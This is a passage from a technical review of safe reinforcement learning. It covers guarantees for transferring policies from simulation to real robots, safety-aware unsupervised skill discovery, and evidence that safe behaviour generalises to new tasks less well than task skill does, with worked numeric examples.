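Only one full training run compared a robust guide with an ordinary one, using a robot that was 50% heavier and had half the friction. With the robust guide, the cost was close to zero from the start and the student earned more reward early on. The researchers chose this combination because it was the hardest for the average guide, so it may not have been the hardest for the robust guide.

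It is also unclear exactly how the guide and the student shared control, because two versions of the paper describe different rules but have the same result tables. In the earlier version, *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2024), the guide acts only on steps with a positive cost. In the 2025 version, the guide keeps control after the first cost.

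### Exploring until the predictions become uncertain

A policy that must be safe on both slippery and dry floors has to brake early even on the dry ones. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves a similar result for reward. If two environments require different actions in the same state, a policy that cannot tell them apart will earn less reward than it could in at least one of them, however much data it has. The paper's agent estimates which environment it is in from recent experience. It acts cautiously at first and takes more risk as the estimate improves.

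SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues that hands control to a cautious starting policy before the cost limit is reached, also relaxes as it learns. Its estimate of future cost includes a charge for uncertainty:

$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c_t+\lambda\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big]$$

In the sum, the agent follows the starting policy after the first action. σ measures how much several neural networks' predictions of the next state differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

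Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 2. It is about to drive quickly towards a hazard, and the networks predict a further cost of 3 if the starting policy takes over afterwards. They have little data on the slippery floor, so their predictions differ, which adds a penalty of 7. The total is 12, so the starting policy takes over immediately. After more driving, the networks predict similar stopping distances and the penalty falls to 2. The total is now 7, so the robot may go ahead.

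The new policy trains inside the learned model, where a crash does no damage. Each simulated attempt ends when the starting policy would take over, with a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the starting policy would earn from there. The new policy therefore earns more by avoiding a takeover if it can safely do better by itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree, which provides data to reduce the uncertainty. Without the early endings, the agent continued to incur high costs in two tasks.

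### What SOOPER's guarantee requires

SOOPER's guarantee depends on more than correct margins of error on the networks' predictions. Random disturbances must follow a normal distribution. The environment must respond smoothly to changes in state and action, with known limits on how sharp and how complex that response can be. The starting policy must be safe in every environment the designer considers possible, and the real environment must be one of them.

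The last assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. To prepare for the polished floor, the designer would have to include half the usual grip among the possibilities before training the starting policy. If the lowest grip included is 70% of the usual level, the starting policy may be unsafe on that floor, and SOOPER then has no reliable policy to fall back on.

The theorem also prescribes a value for λ that can be impractically large. With a discount of 0.99, four state variables, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the remaining constants set to 1, λ is 2,970. A disagreement of 0.001 at one step would then add about 3 to the estimated cost. In the experiments, λ was an adjustable setting. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, higher values kept the cost within the limit more consistently but reduced the reward.

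### Simulated gaps and a real car

In the five simulated tasks on which SOOPER stayed within its limit, the physics changed after the starting policy had trained. Wendl and colleagues prepared the starting policies with *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which builds on domain randomisation, a method that trains a policy in many versions of a simulator with different physical settings. As and colleagues point out that domain randomisation alone is prone to unsafe behaviour. SPiDR therefore adds to the cost wherever what happens next differs between versions.

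In four of the tasks, the preparation varied quantities such as the pole's length, a walking robot's torso length or the strength of the motors, so the starting policies had some training on the kinds of change they would encounter. The simulated race car was a harder test because its training model left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which the test model included.

The researchers also added random noise of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. The starting policies had been trained without this noise, and the theorem's assumptions did not cover it, but SOOPER still met its limits on all five tasks.

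On the physical car, SOOPER had to reach a goal behind three tyres while sending commands 60 times a second, despite delays in the controls and position measurements. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions had a higher cost. The experiment tested two starting policies, one from a simulator and one trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, with five seeds each. The average cost stayed within the limit for both. The simulator-trained policy had collected the recordings, so even the second version relied on a policy that could already drive the real car.

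### From a simplified quadrotor to a full model

A simulator can also leave out part of how the real machine behaves. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone that moves sideways by tilting. The policy is trained on a simplified model in which the drone adopts any commanded tilt instantly. It is then transferred "zero-shot", meaning without further training, to a full model in which an inner controller takes time to rotate the body. The drone is a cascade system because its tilt affects its position, but its position does not affect its tilt.

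The researchers prove that the probability of staying safe for a whole flight is at least

$$1-\delta-\frac{L\,(e_0+\beta D)}{1-\alpha}$$

where the symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the permitted probability of failure in the simplified model.
- e₀ is the initial tracking error, the expected difference between the commanded and the actual tilt.
- α is the fraction of the tracking error that remains after each step.
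- β is how much a change in the command adds to the error.
- D is an upper limit on the total expected change in the commands over the flight.
- L is how strongly a tilt error affects the probabilities of the next position and speed.

The proof adds up the effect of the tracking error at each step. If the error shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step, these effects form a geometric series, whose sum gives the factor 1/(1 − α).

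Suppose δ is 0.025, e₀ is 0, α and β are 0.5, L is 0.01 per degree and the commands change by 10 degrees in total. These changes reduce the lower bound on the probability of safety by 0.1, to 0.875. With a slower controller (α = 0.9), the bound is only 0.475. If the commands change by 100 degrees in total, even the faster controller's bound is below zero and provides no guarantee. A long flight with many small corrections can therefore make the bound useless, even if the drone stays far from danger.

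Rabiei and colleagues tested the policy on a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane and had to reach a goal on the edge of the safe area. They varied how quickly the inner controller responded and how well it damped oscillations, and ran 100 flights per setting. Failures occurred only with slow, poorly damped controllers (a natural frequency of at most 5 radians per second and a damping ratio of at most 0.6), which also had the largest tracking errors.

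The pattern agrees with the theorem, but the experiment doesn't test the bound itself. The equations for the simulated drone contain no random noise, so even a tiny tilt error is certain to produce a different next state, and no finite L exists. Training also used a looser safety limit. The theorem limits the expected number of unsafe steps per flight to 0.025, but training limited the average share of unsafe steps to 2.5%, which would allow 10 in a flight of 400 steps.

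### What a user can check beforehand

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that requires a baseline policy that already runs safely in the real environment. Before a simulator-trained candidate replaces the baseline, Dejavu uses importance sampling to estimate the candidate's expected cost from the baseline's recorded runs. It multiplies each recorded cost by how much more or less likely the candidate was than the baseline to take the recorded actions up to that point. The candidate takes control only if an upper confidence bound on its expected cost is within the limit. This guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy, though a poor simulator can waste data on bad candidates.

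The candidate has to stay close to the baseline, because small differences in their action probabilities multiply with each step. If it is 10% more likely than the baseline to take each recorded action, a cost after 100 steps has a weight of about 13,800. Dejavu therefore caps the weights, and its guarantee assumes that they never reach the cap. If they do, the estimated cost is too low and an unsafe candidate could pass. A user can check for this by seeing whether the average capped weight has fallen below 1.

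Each test adds a chance of error, so Dejavu divides a fixed error budget among the tests. With a budget of 5%, the simplest schedule allows 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third, and the sum never exceeds 5%.

| Guarantee | Assumption about the gap | Can a user check it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe guide | Future costs are the same in both environments | Only with measurements from the real environment |
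| Zubia and colleagues | The real physics is within the range where the guide is safe | Partly, by testing the guide in simulation, if the real range is known |
| Wendl and colleagues | The starting policy is safe in reality and the margins of error are correct | Partly, by running the starting policy, but the margins are hard to verify |
| Rabiei and colleagues | The models differ only in how well the tilt follows its command | Tracking error can be measured, but L is harder to establish |
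| Tangri and Calliess | None about the simulator, but the baseline must be safe and the weights must stay below the cap | Yes, statistically, from the baseline's recorded runs |

The quadrotor's tracking error is the easiest of these quantities to measure without risking a crash, since the drone can tilt on a test stand. But the bound doesn't cover wind or a heavier load, which would change how the drone moves even if its tilt were perfect. Dejavu covers such differences because its data come from the real environment. But it can't help with the first policy in a new environment unless a safe baseline already exists.

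A successful test can also become outdated if the floor later gets more slippery. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) proposes a policy that detects when the dynamics have changed too much and stops acting, with guarantees that hold for changes of any size. This suits a wheeled robot that can safely stand still, but a quadrotor in the air would need another controller to land it.

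## Using unsupervised skills to learn what is safe

Several methods so far rely on people to prepare examples of danger, such as Recovery RL's scripted collisions and SEVI's recorded rescues. Skill discovery could supply such examples automatically. Like the safe guide, the agent trains without a task reward, but it learns many different behaviours instead of one. Some may reach a useful place and others may crash, and a robot can learn from both.

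### How an agent learns distinct skills

At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill code z at random and keeps it until the end. The policy receives the code together with the state, so it can behave differently for each code. In *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues introduced a method called DIAYN, in which a second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the code from the states the agent visits. The aim is to maximise the mutual information between states and skills:

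$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)$$

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the code beforehand, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing a state. The random draw fixes the first term, so the agent has to lower the second by making its code easier to guess. For each state it receives the reward

$$r=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct code and p is the probability of drawing that code.

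Suppose the floor-crossing robot has four skills, each drawn with probability 0.25, and skill 1 ends up in the north-east corner slightly more often than the others. Once the discriminator has learned this, it might give skill 1 a probability of 0.9 there, and the robot then receives a reward of log(0.9/0.25) = 1.28 for each step it spends there using skill 1. In the middle of the room, where every skill is equally likely, the reward is 0. In a corner that belongs to another skill, where the discriminator gives skill 1 a probability of 0.05, the reward is −1.61. Each skill therefore settles in its own part of the room.

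With four skills, the reward can never exceed log 4, or about 1.39, and skills that stand still a few centimetres apart can earn as much as skills that cross the room. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) criticises mutual information because it can rank two sets of skills equally even when one explores much more. The agent also has little incentive to visit new places. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) shows that, in a small grid world with two skills, the agent earns the most in familiar states where the skills are easy to tell apart, and nothing in states it has never visited.

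Later methods therefore reward distance. A network φ maps each state to a point, z becomes a direction, and the reward for a step is (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z. If z points east, the robot earns reward for going east and none for going north. But neither kind of reward accounts for danger. Moving into a hazard zone is rewarded like any other movement, and a robot can earn reward for lying on its back because that is easy to tell from standing.

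### A safe set made of past successes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) uses discovered skills to produce training data for a safe set. It takes the idea of a safe set from *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), where the set contains the states from which the agent has already completed its task. These states are safe in the sense that the agent can avoid an accident by finishing the task as it did before. The set excludes even harmless states if no successful attempt has passed through them.

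A network f learns to recognise these states. Its training target is

$$\max\big(\mathbb{1}[s_t\text{ was on a successful attempt}],\ \gamma_S\,f(s_{t+1})\big)$$

so a state from a failed attempt still gets some credit if it led to a good state. Quessy and colleagues set γ_S to 0.3. A state one step before a state with a value of 1 gets at least 0.3, and a state two steps before it gets at least 0.09.

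Other networks learn to predict the next state, the future reward, whether the robot has reached the goal and whether it has violated a constraint. Before each action, a planner samples 1,000 sequences of five actions and simulates them with these networks. It keeps the best 100, samples new sequences similar to them, and repeats this five times. A plan is acceptable only if the estimated probability of a violation is at most 0.2 at every step and the final state is in the safe set with a probability of at least 0.2. The robot can therefore leave the safe set, as long as it has a plausible way back within five steps. Both thresholds are lenient, and the probabilities are estimated by learned networks. The robot takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again.

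Wilcox and colleagues tested the planner with and without the safe set, using 10 seeds. Removing the safe set raised the violation rate during training from 0.5% to 1.9% in a navigation task, from 10% to 25% for an arm reaching around an obstacle, and from 11% to 12% for a robot pushing blocks. A version of SAC with Recovery RL's recovery policy had lower violation rates than the full planner in the navigation and pushing tasks, at 0.1% and 5%. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to its lower success rate, since an agent that makes little progress spends less time near the obstacles.

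### When the safe set shrinks

Quessy and colleagues first examined how many demonstrations the method needs, using handwritten controllers to produce them. In their simplest task, a point-like robot steers around a block to a goal and sees its surroundings as a small image. With fewer than 125 demonstrations, the robot never learned to reach the goal. In a second task, where the robot passes through a narrow channel, it needed at least 50. In a third, where the robot controls its acceleration instead of its speed, no number of demonstrations was enough.

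This happened because a robot with few demonstrations often fails to reach the goal, and each failure adds evidence that the states it passed through do not lead to success. The safe set then shrinks, fewer plans are acceptable, and the robot fails even more often. After 50 updates, the safe set had nearly disappeared and the robot stayed at its starting point.

For example, suppose five demonstrations pass through a state near the start and reach the goal, but the robot's own attempts then pass through the same state and fail. If neighbouring states have a similar record, f falls to about 0.22 after 25 failures and 0.14 after 45. f can therefore fall below 0.2 even if nothing dangerous happened in that state.

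Their remedy, optimistic forgetting, deletes the most recent 25 episodes from the training data if the return over those episodes was too low. In the example, this would delete the first 25 failures and move f back towards 1. With this change, the simplest task needed 25 demonstrations instead of 125, and the robot that controls its acceleration learned to reach its goal with 125. The method assumes that at least some of the original demonstrations were successful.

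Forgetting could also make the robot less safe. The rule depends only on the return, so it deletes an episode that ended in a collision as readily as one in which the robot hesitated at the start. Lipton and colleagues designed intrinsic fear to prevent this kind of forgetting. Quessy and colleagues report returns and maps of the safe set but no violation counts, so their results do not show whether the robot collided more often once it began to explore again.

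### Demonstrations from discovered skills

They then replaced the handwritten controllers with skills. DIAYN alone was unsuitable, because none of the skills in their test reached the goal. They used an extension called state marginal matching, with the reward

$$r_z(s)=\log p^*(s)-\log\rho_{\pi_z}(s)+\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

The last two terms are DIAYN's reward. The second term, in which ρ is how often the skill visits a state, encourages the agent to go where it has rarely been. The first term attracts it to states that the designer prefers, here those close to the goal. (As printed, p* is equal to the distance from the goal, which would reward the robot for staying away, so the experiments presumably used a version that falls with distance.)

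Quessy and colleagues also had to add a penalty for violations and a bonus for reaching the goal, because otherwise the robot got stuck on the block. They reduced the weight of the diversity terms to 0.1 so the robot would make progress towards the goal. The skills therefore relied on substantial task information. The designer supplied the goal's position and a definition of a violation, and the skills were free to vary mainly in how the robot moved.

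After 4 million training steps with four skills, the researchers ran each skill and kept those that reached the goal. One of these supplied 100 successful demonstrations. The researchers also recorded 100 demonstrations of collisions, which all four skills produced, by starting the robot at random positions. Recording collisions is easy in a simulator, but with a real robot, someone would have to place it next to an obstacle many times and let it crash.

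They compared this dataset with 200 demonstrations from the handwritten controllers, and with a mixture of successes from an ordinary SAC agent and collisions from a controller. The robot learned fastest from the controllers' data. The skill and the SAC agent both had trouble stopping at the goal, so their data gave the robot estimates of future reward that were less sharply centred there.

After 50 episodes of further learning, however, the skill-trained robot had the broader safe set. Quessy and colleagues argue that diverse data make exploration safer because the robot has seen more ways to fail. That is plausible, but a broader safe set also lets the robot enter more places, and without a count of collisions we cannot tell whether those places were really safe.

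The unsupervised test covered only the simplest task, with the robot's position as input instead of an image. State marginal matching found no useful skill in a reasonable time for the robot that controls its acceleration, and versions with 16 or 64 skills took too long to train. In the one task where it worked, the skill it found replaced a hand-written controller that drives to two intermediate points and then to the goal. The approach would be more valuable in tasks where nobody can write such a controller, but a goal-reaching skill is also hardest to find in those tasks.

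### Safe skills on a real robot

Those experiments ran in a simulator, where crashes did no damage. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard et al., 2025) describes skill discovery on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, so the discovery process had to limit falls. The method, URSA, describes a skill by the average of certain features over time. If the features record which feet are on the ground, the values 0.8, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 describe a gait that keeps each left foot on the ground 80% of the time and each right foot 30%, perhaps a limp. URSA can also learn its own features, here by compressing the joint angles and body height into two numbers.

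For each skill, the policy maximises reward (here mainly for moving forward) under two constraints. Its average features must stay close to the chosen description, and its expected future cost must not exceed zero. The user writes the cost, which for this robot was

$$c=0.7-u$$

where u measures how upright the robot is. A Lagrangian penalty enforces both constraints, with multipliers that depend on the state and the skill. When the safety multiplier is high, the policy largely ignores both the reward and the skill and concentrates on staying upright. URSA also keeps a store of 4,096 skill descriptions, adds new ones only from safe states, and picks its next skill from near the stored ones.

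The cost becomes negative when the robot is very upright, so time spent upright can offset time spent on the ground. If u runs from 0 to 1, a perfectly upright robot has a cost of −0.3 per step and one lying flat has a cost of 0.7. A skill that spends 70% of its time perfectly upright and 30% lying flat has an average cost of zero, so it can satisfy the constraint. In a second experiment, where the skills had to match chosen speeds and turning rates, Grillotti and colleagues removed this weakness by using a cost that could not fall below zero.

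The robot collected five hours of experience, but most of the training took place inside a learned model of its movements. People had to carry the robot back whenever it left the test area. The average reward rose steadily, but the researchers do not report how often the robot fell, so the safety constraint's effect on real falls is unknown.

URSA's skills were tested for reuse on a robot with joints or whole legs disabled. A search procedure tried eight skills, using the results so far to choose the next one, and kept the best. URSA earned the highest return in five of nine simulated cases and three of five real ones, though each real case had only two runs. When the simulated robot lost a whole leg, a method that had learned eight near-optimal gaits often did better than URSA.

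The damage test measured performance, and the search chose skills by expected return without considering safety separately. A gait that is stable on four legs may topple the robot on three. Falling lowers the return, so the search would tend to abandon such a gait, but only after trying it and falling.

### Skills that people prefer

A formula such as 0.7 − u works when danger is easy to describe. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, instead ask a person to compare pairs of short clips and choose the better one. Karimpanal and Rana also worked on the prior built from earlier tasks. Their new method, HaSD, trains a network to give each step a score r^H, such that the clip with the higher total is more likely to be the preferred one. If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 0.73. The agent then learns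 from

$$r=\alpha\,r^{H}+(\phi(s')-\phi(s))\cdot z$$

where α sets the balance between human preferences and diversity. One version gives α to the policy as an input, so that a user can adjust the balance after training without more feedback.

In most experiments, a program replaced the person and chose between clips using a hidden reward that favoured travelling far and penalised hazards, so someone still had to write down what was dangerous. In a separate test, the researchers compared 1,400 pairs of clips themselves in about an hour, with similar but noisier results. With only 40 comparisons, the skills matched the preferences no better than skills learned without feedback.

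To test the skills on a later task, Hussonnois and colleagues trained a second policy to reach random goals in a round room with four hazards. This policy chose which skill to use at each step, received a reward only at the goal, and was given no information about the hazards. The table shows averages over nine seeds.

| How the skills were learned | Goals reached | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
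| LSD, the same distance reward without preferences | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Preferences first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| True reward first, then diversity | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD cut the cost by 44% compared with LSD and reached almost as many goals. Skills trained to put preferences first were safer still, but covered less of the room and so missed many goals. This is good evidence that caution learned with the skills can carry over to a new goal. However, the hazards stayed in the same places and the robot sensed only its own position, so it may have memorised where not to go. The remaining cost may come partly from switching skills at every step, since a skill that is safe when run from start to finish may not be safe when the robot keeps switching between skills.

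HaSD does little for safety early in training. The agent explores without any feedback for the first 30,000 steps, and a person can reject a dangerous behaviour only after the robot has shown it. Hussonnois and colleagues measured the finished skills but did not count violations during training.

### Labels instead of comparisons

Asking people to compare pairs of clips becomes inefficient when a robot should learn many kinds of behaviour. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) therefore has people label each clip with the behaviour they see, such as "running" or "jumping", or as irrelevant. If half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest are divided equally among four useful behaviours, a label is informative half the time. A comparison meant to teach one particular behaviour is informative only if one clip shows it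 and the other does not. The paper's formula counts only cases where the first clip shows the behaviour, which gives a chance of 11%. With 16 useful behaviours, that chance falls to 3%, while the figure for labels remains 50%.

The new method, SRSD, rewards the agent for behaviour that a network trained on these labels rates as useful. With 1,400 simulated labels, it generally did better than the earlier methods on later tasks with four simulated robots, although its advantage over HaSD was clear only after further training on each task. But the useful behaviours were the later tasks themselves, and the simulated labels came from those tasks' rewards, so the agent had in effect received hints about the tasks in advance.

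Hussonnois and colleagues measured usefulness and did not count violations. The labels do not separate harmless from dangerous behaviour, because a robot that stands still and one that falls over can both be labelled irrelevant. One skill the simulated Cheetah robot learned was a backflip.

*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) treats flipping the same robot as unsafe. A simulated teacher labels clips as good, neutral or bad, and a clip is bad if any part of it is unsafe. For most tasks, 40 clips of 20 steps each were enough. COLLIE extends these labels to other states by measuring distance in the space of φ, where one step can move the agent by at most 1. This works better than comparing raw sensor readings, because a standing robot and a fallen one can have almost the same position.

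The agent's usual reward for movement is then multiplied by a weight between 0 and 2. For example, a state that is 0.5 from the nearest bad example, 2 from the nearest neutral one and 3 from the nearest good one has a weight of 0.30. Because the weight is never negative, entering a bad area earns the agent less reward but no penalty, and a skill may still cross one to reach open ground.

Luan and colleagues scored each set of skills by the number of safe grid cells it visited minus the number of unsafe ones. When the Ant robot was supposed to stay in the northern half of its map, COLLIE scored 1,333, while METRA, a distance-based method that uses no labels, scored −1,426. When the only danger was a hole, METRA scored slightly higher than COLLIE, 1,179 to 1,149.

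They also ran all the learned skills on later Ant tasks with penalties for entering dangerous areas. In the northern task, COLLIE's skills earned 1,054 on average, compared with −1,897 for METRA. In a task where the robot had to stay within a limited range, COLLIE's average was −913, although its best skill earned 674. DIAYN averaged 210 because its skills hardly moved the robot. A COLLIE user would therefore need to pick the right skill for that task, and finding it by trial and error could send the robot out of bounds many times.

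## Whether safe behaviour generalises less well than task skill

In several of the earlier tests, an agent could still do its job after the task or the environment changed, but less safely than before. Each case had its own cause, such as a moved wall or a floor with less grip. A more general question is whether safe behaviour transfers to new tasks less well than task skill does.

### Catastrophes after 1,000 practice environments

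In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on varying numbers of small grid worlds and tested them on new ones. Even agents that performed almost perfectly on 1,000 training grids did not reliably avoid catastrophes on unseen grids.

Two simple changes made catastrophes much rarer in the grids but did not eliminate them. One averaged the predictions of several Q-networks, whose disagreement also gives a measure of uncertainty. The other used a classifier to recognise and block dangerous actions.

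Similar methods did not help significantly in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. In a grid, the danger is usually one step away, so blocking a single action is enough. In a platform game, a badly timed jump may end in a catastrophe several steps later, when the character is already in the air. The networks' uncertainty still helped to predict whether a catastrophe in CoinRun was a few steps away and a person should step in.

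*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) used practice in varied environments to make agents more careful in new ones. The agent first learns from many source environments to model the results of its actions and how uncertain those results are. In a new environment, it avoids actions that the model predicts could lead to a catastrophe. In tests that included driving and object manipulation, the agent had fewer failures and earned more reward than agents using other adaptation methods.

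These experiments don't show whether safety carries over badly because of how agents are trained or because of something about safety itself. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that safety itself is at least part of the reason, because the safe way to do a task depends on the task in a more complex way than the most direct way does.

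### Small changes in the task, large changes in behaviour

Suppose the floor-crossing robot has two possible goals, 10 centimetres apart and 5 metres away. If it ignores safety, it drives straight to either one, and the two headings differ by about 1 degree. Now suppose a hazard with a radius of half a metre lies halfway along the route, with one goal slightly to the left of its centre line and the other slightly to the right. The shortest safe route passes to the left of the hazard for the first goal and to the right for the second, so the robot's starting headings now differ by about 23 degrees.

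The Lipschitz constant measures this kind of sensitivity. For a rule K that assigns a controller to every task Q, it is the largest possible ratio between the change in the controller and the change in the task:

$$\operatorname{Lip}(K)=\sup_{Q_1\neq Q_2}\frac{\|K(Q_1)-K(Q_2)\|}{\|Q_1-Q_2\|}$$

The double bars denote the size of a difference. If the constant is small, similar tasks always need similar controllers, and an agent can handle a new task by doing roughly what it learned on the nearest training task. If the constant is large, that behaviour may not suit the new task, so the agent may need many more training tasks.

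Slutzky and colleagues analyse this in a standard problem from control engineering. The state x changes from one step to the next according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t$$

where u is the control action and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The matrix A describes what the system does by itself, B how the controls affect it, and D how the disturbance does. At each step the reward is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, which penalises both distance from the desired state and control effort. Q defines the task, because it determines which deviations matter and how much. R, the price of effort, is the same for every task.

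The best controller for each task multiplies the state by a matrix K(Q). A controller that ignores safety maximises the expected reward under random disturbances with an average of zero. The safe controller maximises the reward under the worst disturbances within a limit on their total size. Engineers call this H-infinity robustness.

### An example with one number

Both controllers have exact solutions in one dimension. Suppose the robot has to follow a painted line, and x is its distance from the line. Without steering, 10% of that distance remains after each step, so A is 0.1. B and R are both 1, and the task is a single weight q between 0 and 1 for how much the distance matters. The table shows how much each controller steers back towards the line, as a percentage of the current distance.

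| Weight q | Ordinary controller | Safe controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.045 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 0.09 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 10% |

The safe controller goes through its entire range between q = 0 and q = 0.09. At q = 0.09 it steers by 10%, which cancels all the deviation that would otherwise remain, so steering harder has no benefit. The ordinary controller changes gradually over the whole range of tasks. The maximum slope is 1.11 for the safe controller and 0.10 for the ordinary one. If the nearest training task differs from the new one by 0.02, copying its controller can therefore cause an error of up to 0.022 with the safe controller, but only 0.002 with the ordinary one.

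The example also shows that the Lipschitz constant is a flawed measure of difficulty, because it depends only on the steepest part. For any q above 0.09, the safe controller is constant and therefore easier to learn than the ordinary one. An agent would have trouble only with the 9% of tasks where the safe controller changes quickly. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is a stand-in for generalisation and rely on earlier research to connect the two.

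### The theorem

For systems with more dimensions, Slutzky and colleagues prove that

$$\operatorname{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\ \operatorname{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here ‖A‖, the norm of A, is the largest factor by which A can stretch any state in one step. If it is 0.1, at least 90% of any deviation disappears each step without control. ‖B‖ measures the strength of the controls, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is large if effort is only lightly penalised in at least one direction. The alignment factor α is at most 1, and equals 1 if the system settles most slowly in the direction where control is strongest and least penalised.

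If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the fraction simplifies to 1/(6‖A‖), so the theorem guarantees that the safe controller has the larger constant only when ‖A‖ is below 1/6. With ‖A‖ = 0.1, the safe controller's constant is at least 1.7 times the ordinary one's. With ‖A‖ = 0.2, the lower bound falls to 0.83 times, so the safe controller could be less sensitive than the ordinary one.

The theorem also requires a stability margin, which with these values means that ‖A‖ must be below about 0.26. The matrices A, B, D and R must also be compatible in a way that lets the problem split into separate one-dimensional ones. The guarantee is therefore useful only for systems that return almost to normal without any help. Safety is usually a worry in other systems, such as quadrotors, which do not right themselves after tipping over.

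However, the real difference can be much larger than the guaranteed one. In one dimension, the exact ratio is (1 + A)/A for positive A, which is 11 at A = 0.1 and 6 at A = 0.2. The bound is loose mainly because the proof overestimates how sensitive the ordinary controller is. In the painted-line example, the proof bounds the ordinary controller's constant by 0.6, about six times the true value.

Slutzky and colleagues also tested randomly generated systems with four and eight dimensions. For each system, they compared thousands of tasks and took the largest ratio of the change in the controller to the change in the task. The safe controller was consistently more sensitive, even when ‖A‖ was as high as 0.7 and the theorem's conditions did not hold. So the conclusion seems to apply more widely than the proof, at least for linear systems.

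### Copying a safe teacher and an unsafe one

Slutzky and colleagues then tested whether safe behaviour is harder to learn in practice. In each experiment, one student network learned to copy a teacher that took safety into account, and another to copy a teacher that ignored it. They measured how far each student's actions differed from its own teacher's, both on the training tasks and on new ones.

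The first experiment used the linear control problem in 10 dimensions. In the second, a simulated 27-gram quadcopter had two seconds to fly towards a target. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes (risk avoidance). Another had trained against an adversary that pushed the quadcopter with a force of up to 20% of its weight (risk handling). The students learned from flights to 30 targets and were tested on 10 others.

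In the third experiment, Llama 3.2, a language model with 1 billion parameters, learned to operate customer-management software by copying GPT-5.2. The safe teacher had to follow rules such as warning the user before it saved personal data or entered a phone number with the wrong number of digits. The experiment used 24 types of task for training and six for testing.

| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
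|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Linear control | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (risk avoidance) | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (risk handling) | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Language model | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Language model | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |

For the language model, the error is the percentage of actions that did not match the teacher's. For the other two, it is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. Errors of 144.69, 194.16 and 24.81 therefore correspond to typical differences of about 12%, 14% and 5%.

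On the training tasks, every quadcopter student was within 1% of its teacher on this measure. On unseen targets, students of a safe teacher had an error six to eight times higher than students of the unsafe one. The students reproduced the safe behaviour almost perfectly on new flights to familiar targets, so the higher error was not just a result of learning that behaviour badly.

More training tasks did not remove the gap in the linear problem. In another version of that experiment, the student learned the controller matrices directly from 64,000 tasks. With the unsafe teacher, the error barely rose, from 13.21 on the training tasks to 14.16 on new ones. With the safe teacher, it rose from 1.21 to 1,265.53.

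### Why a larger error may not mean more danger

These errors measure how closely a student copies its teacher, and Slutzky and colleagues do not report how often the students were unsafe. They chose this measure because safety requirements can change how much reward a student can earn, which would make comparing rewards misleading. But a student that copies the unsafe teacher perfectly will fly through a forbidden cube whenever the teacher does, while one that copies the safe teacher with an error of 12% may avoid most of the cubes. The results are therefore not evidence that learning from a safe teacher is useless or worse than learning from an unsafe one.

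The quadcopter test was also hard in a way that many robots' tasks are not, because the student had no sensor for the cubes it had to avoid. Its inputs were the quadcopter's own state and the target's position. The cubes stayed in the same places, but the student had to infer those places from the teacher's flights. If no training flight had to avoid a particular cube, the student could not learn from the data that it was there. In Safety Gym, by contrast, the robot locates hazards with lidar, and Entezami and colleagues' classifier transferred well because its inputs described only the danger.

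In the language-model test, an action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's text exactly. A student could therefore give the user the right warning in slightly different words and be marked wrong. The safe teacher's data contained 324 more actions than the unsafe teacher's because following the rules took extra steps. These extra actions made up about 12% of the safe teacher's data, which is more than the 9-percentage-point gap between the two students on unseen tasks. The gap could therefore come partly from wording, although the students had similar error rates on familiar tasks, where wording could also differ.

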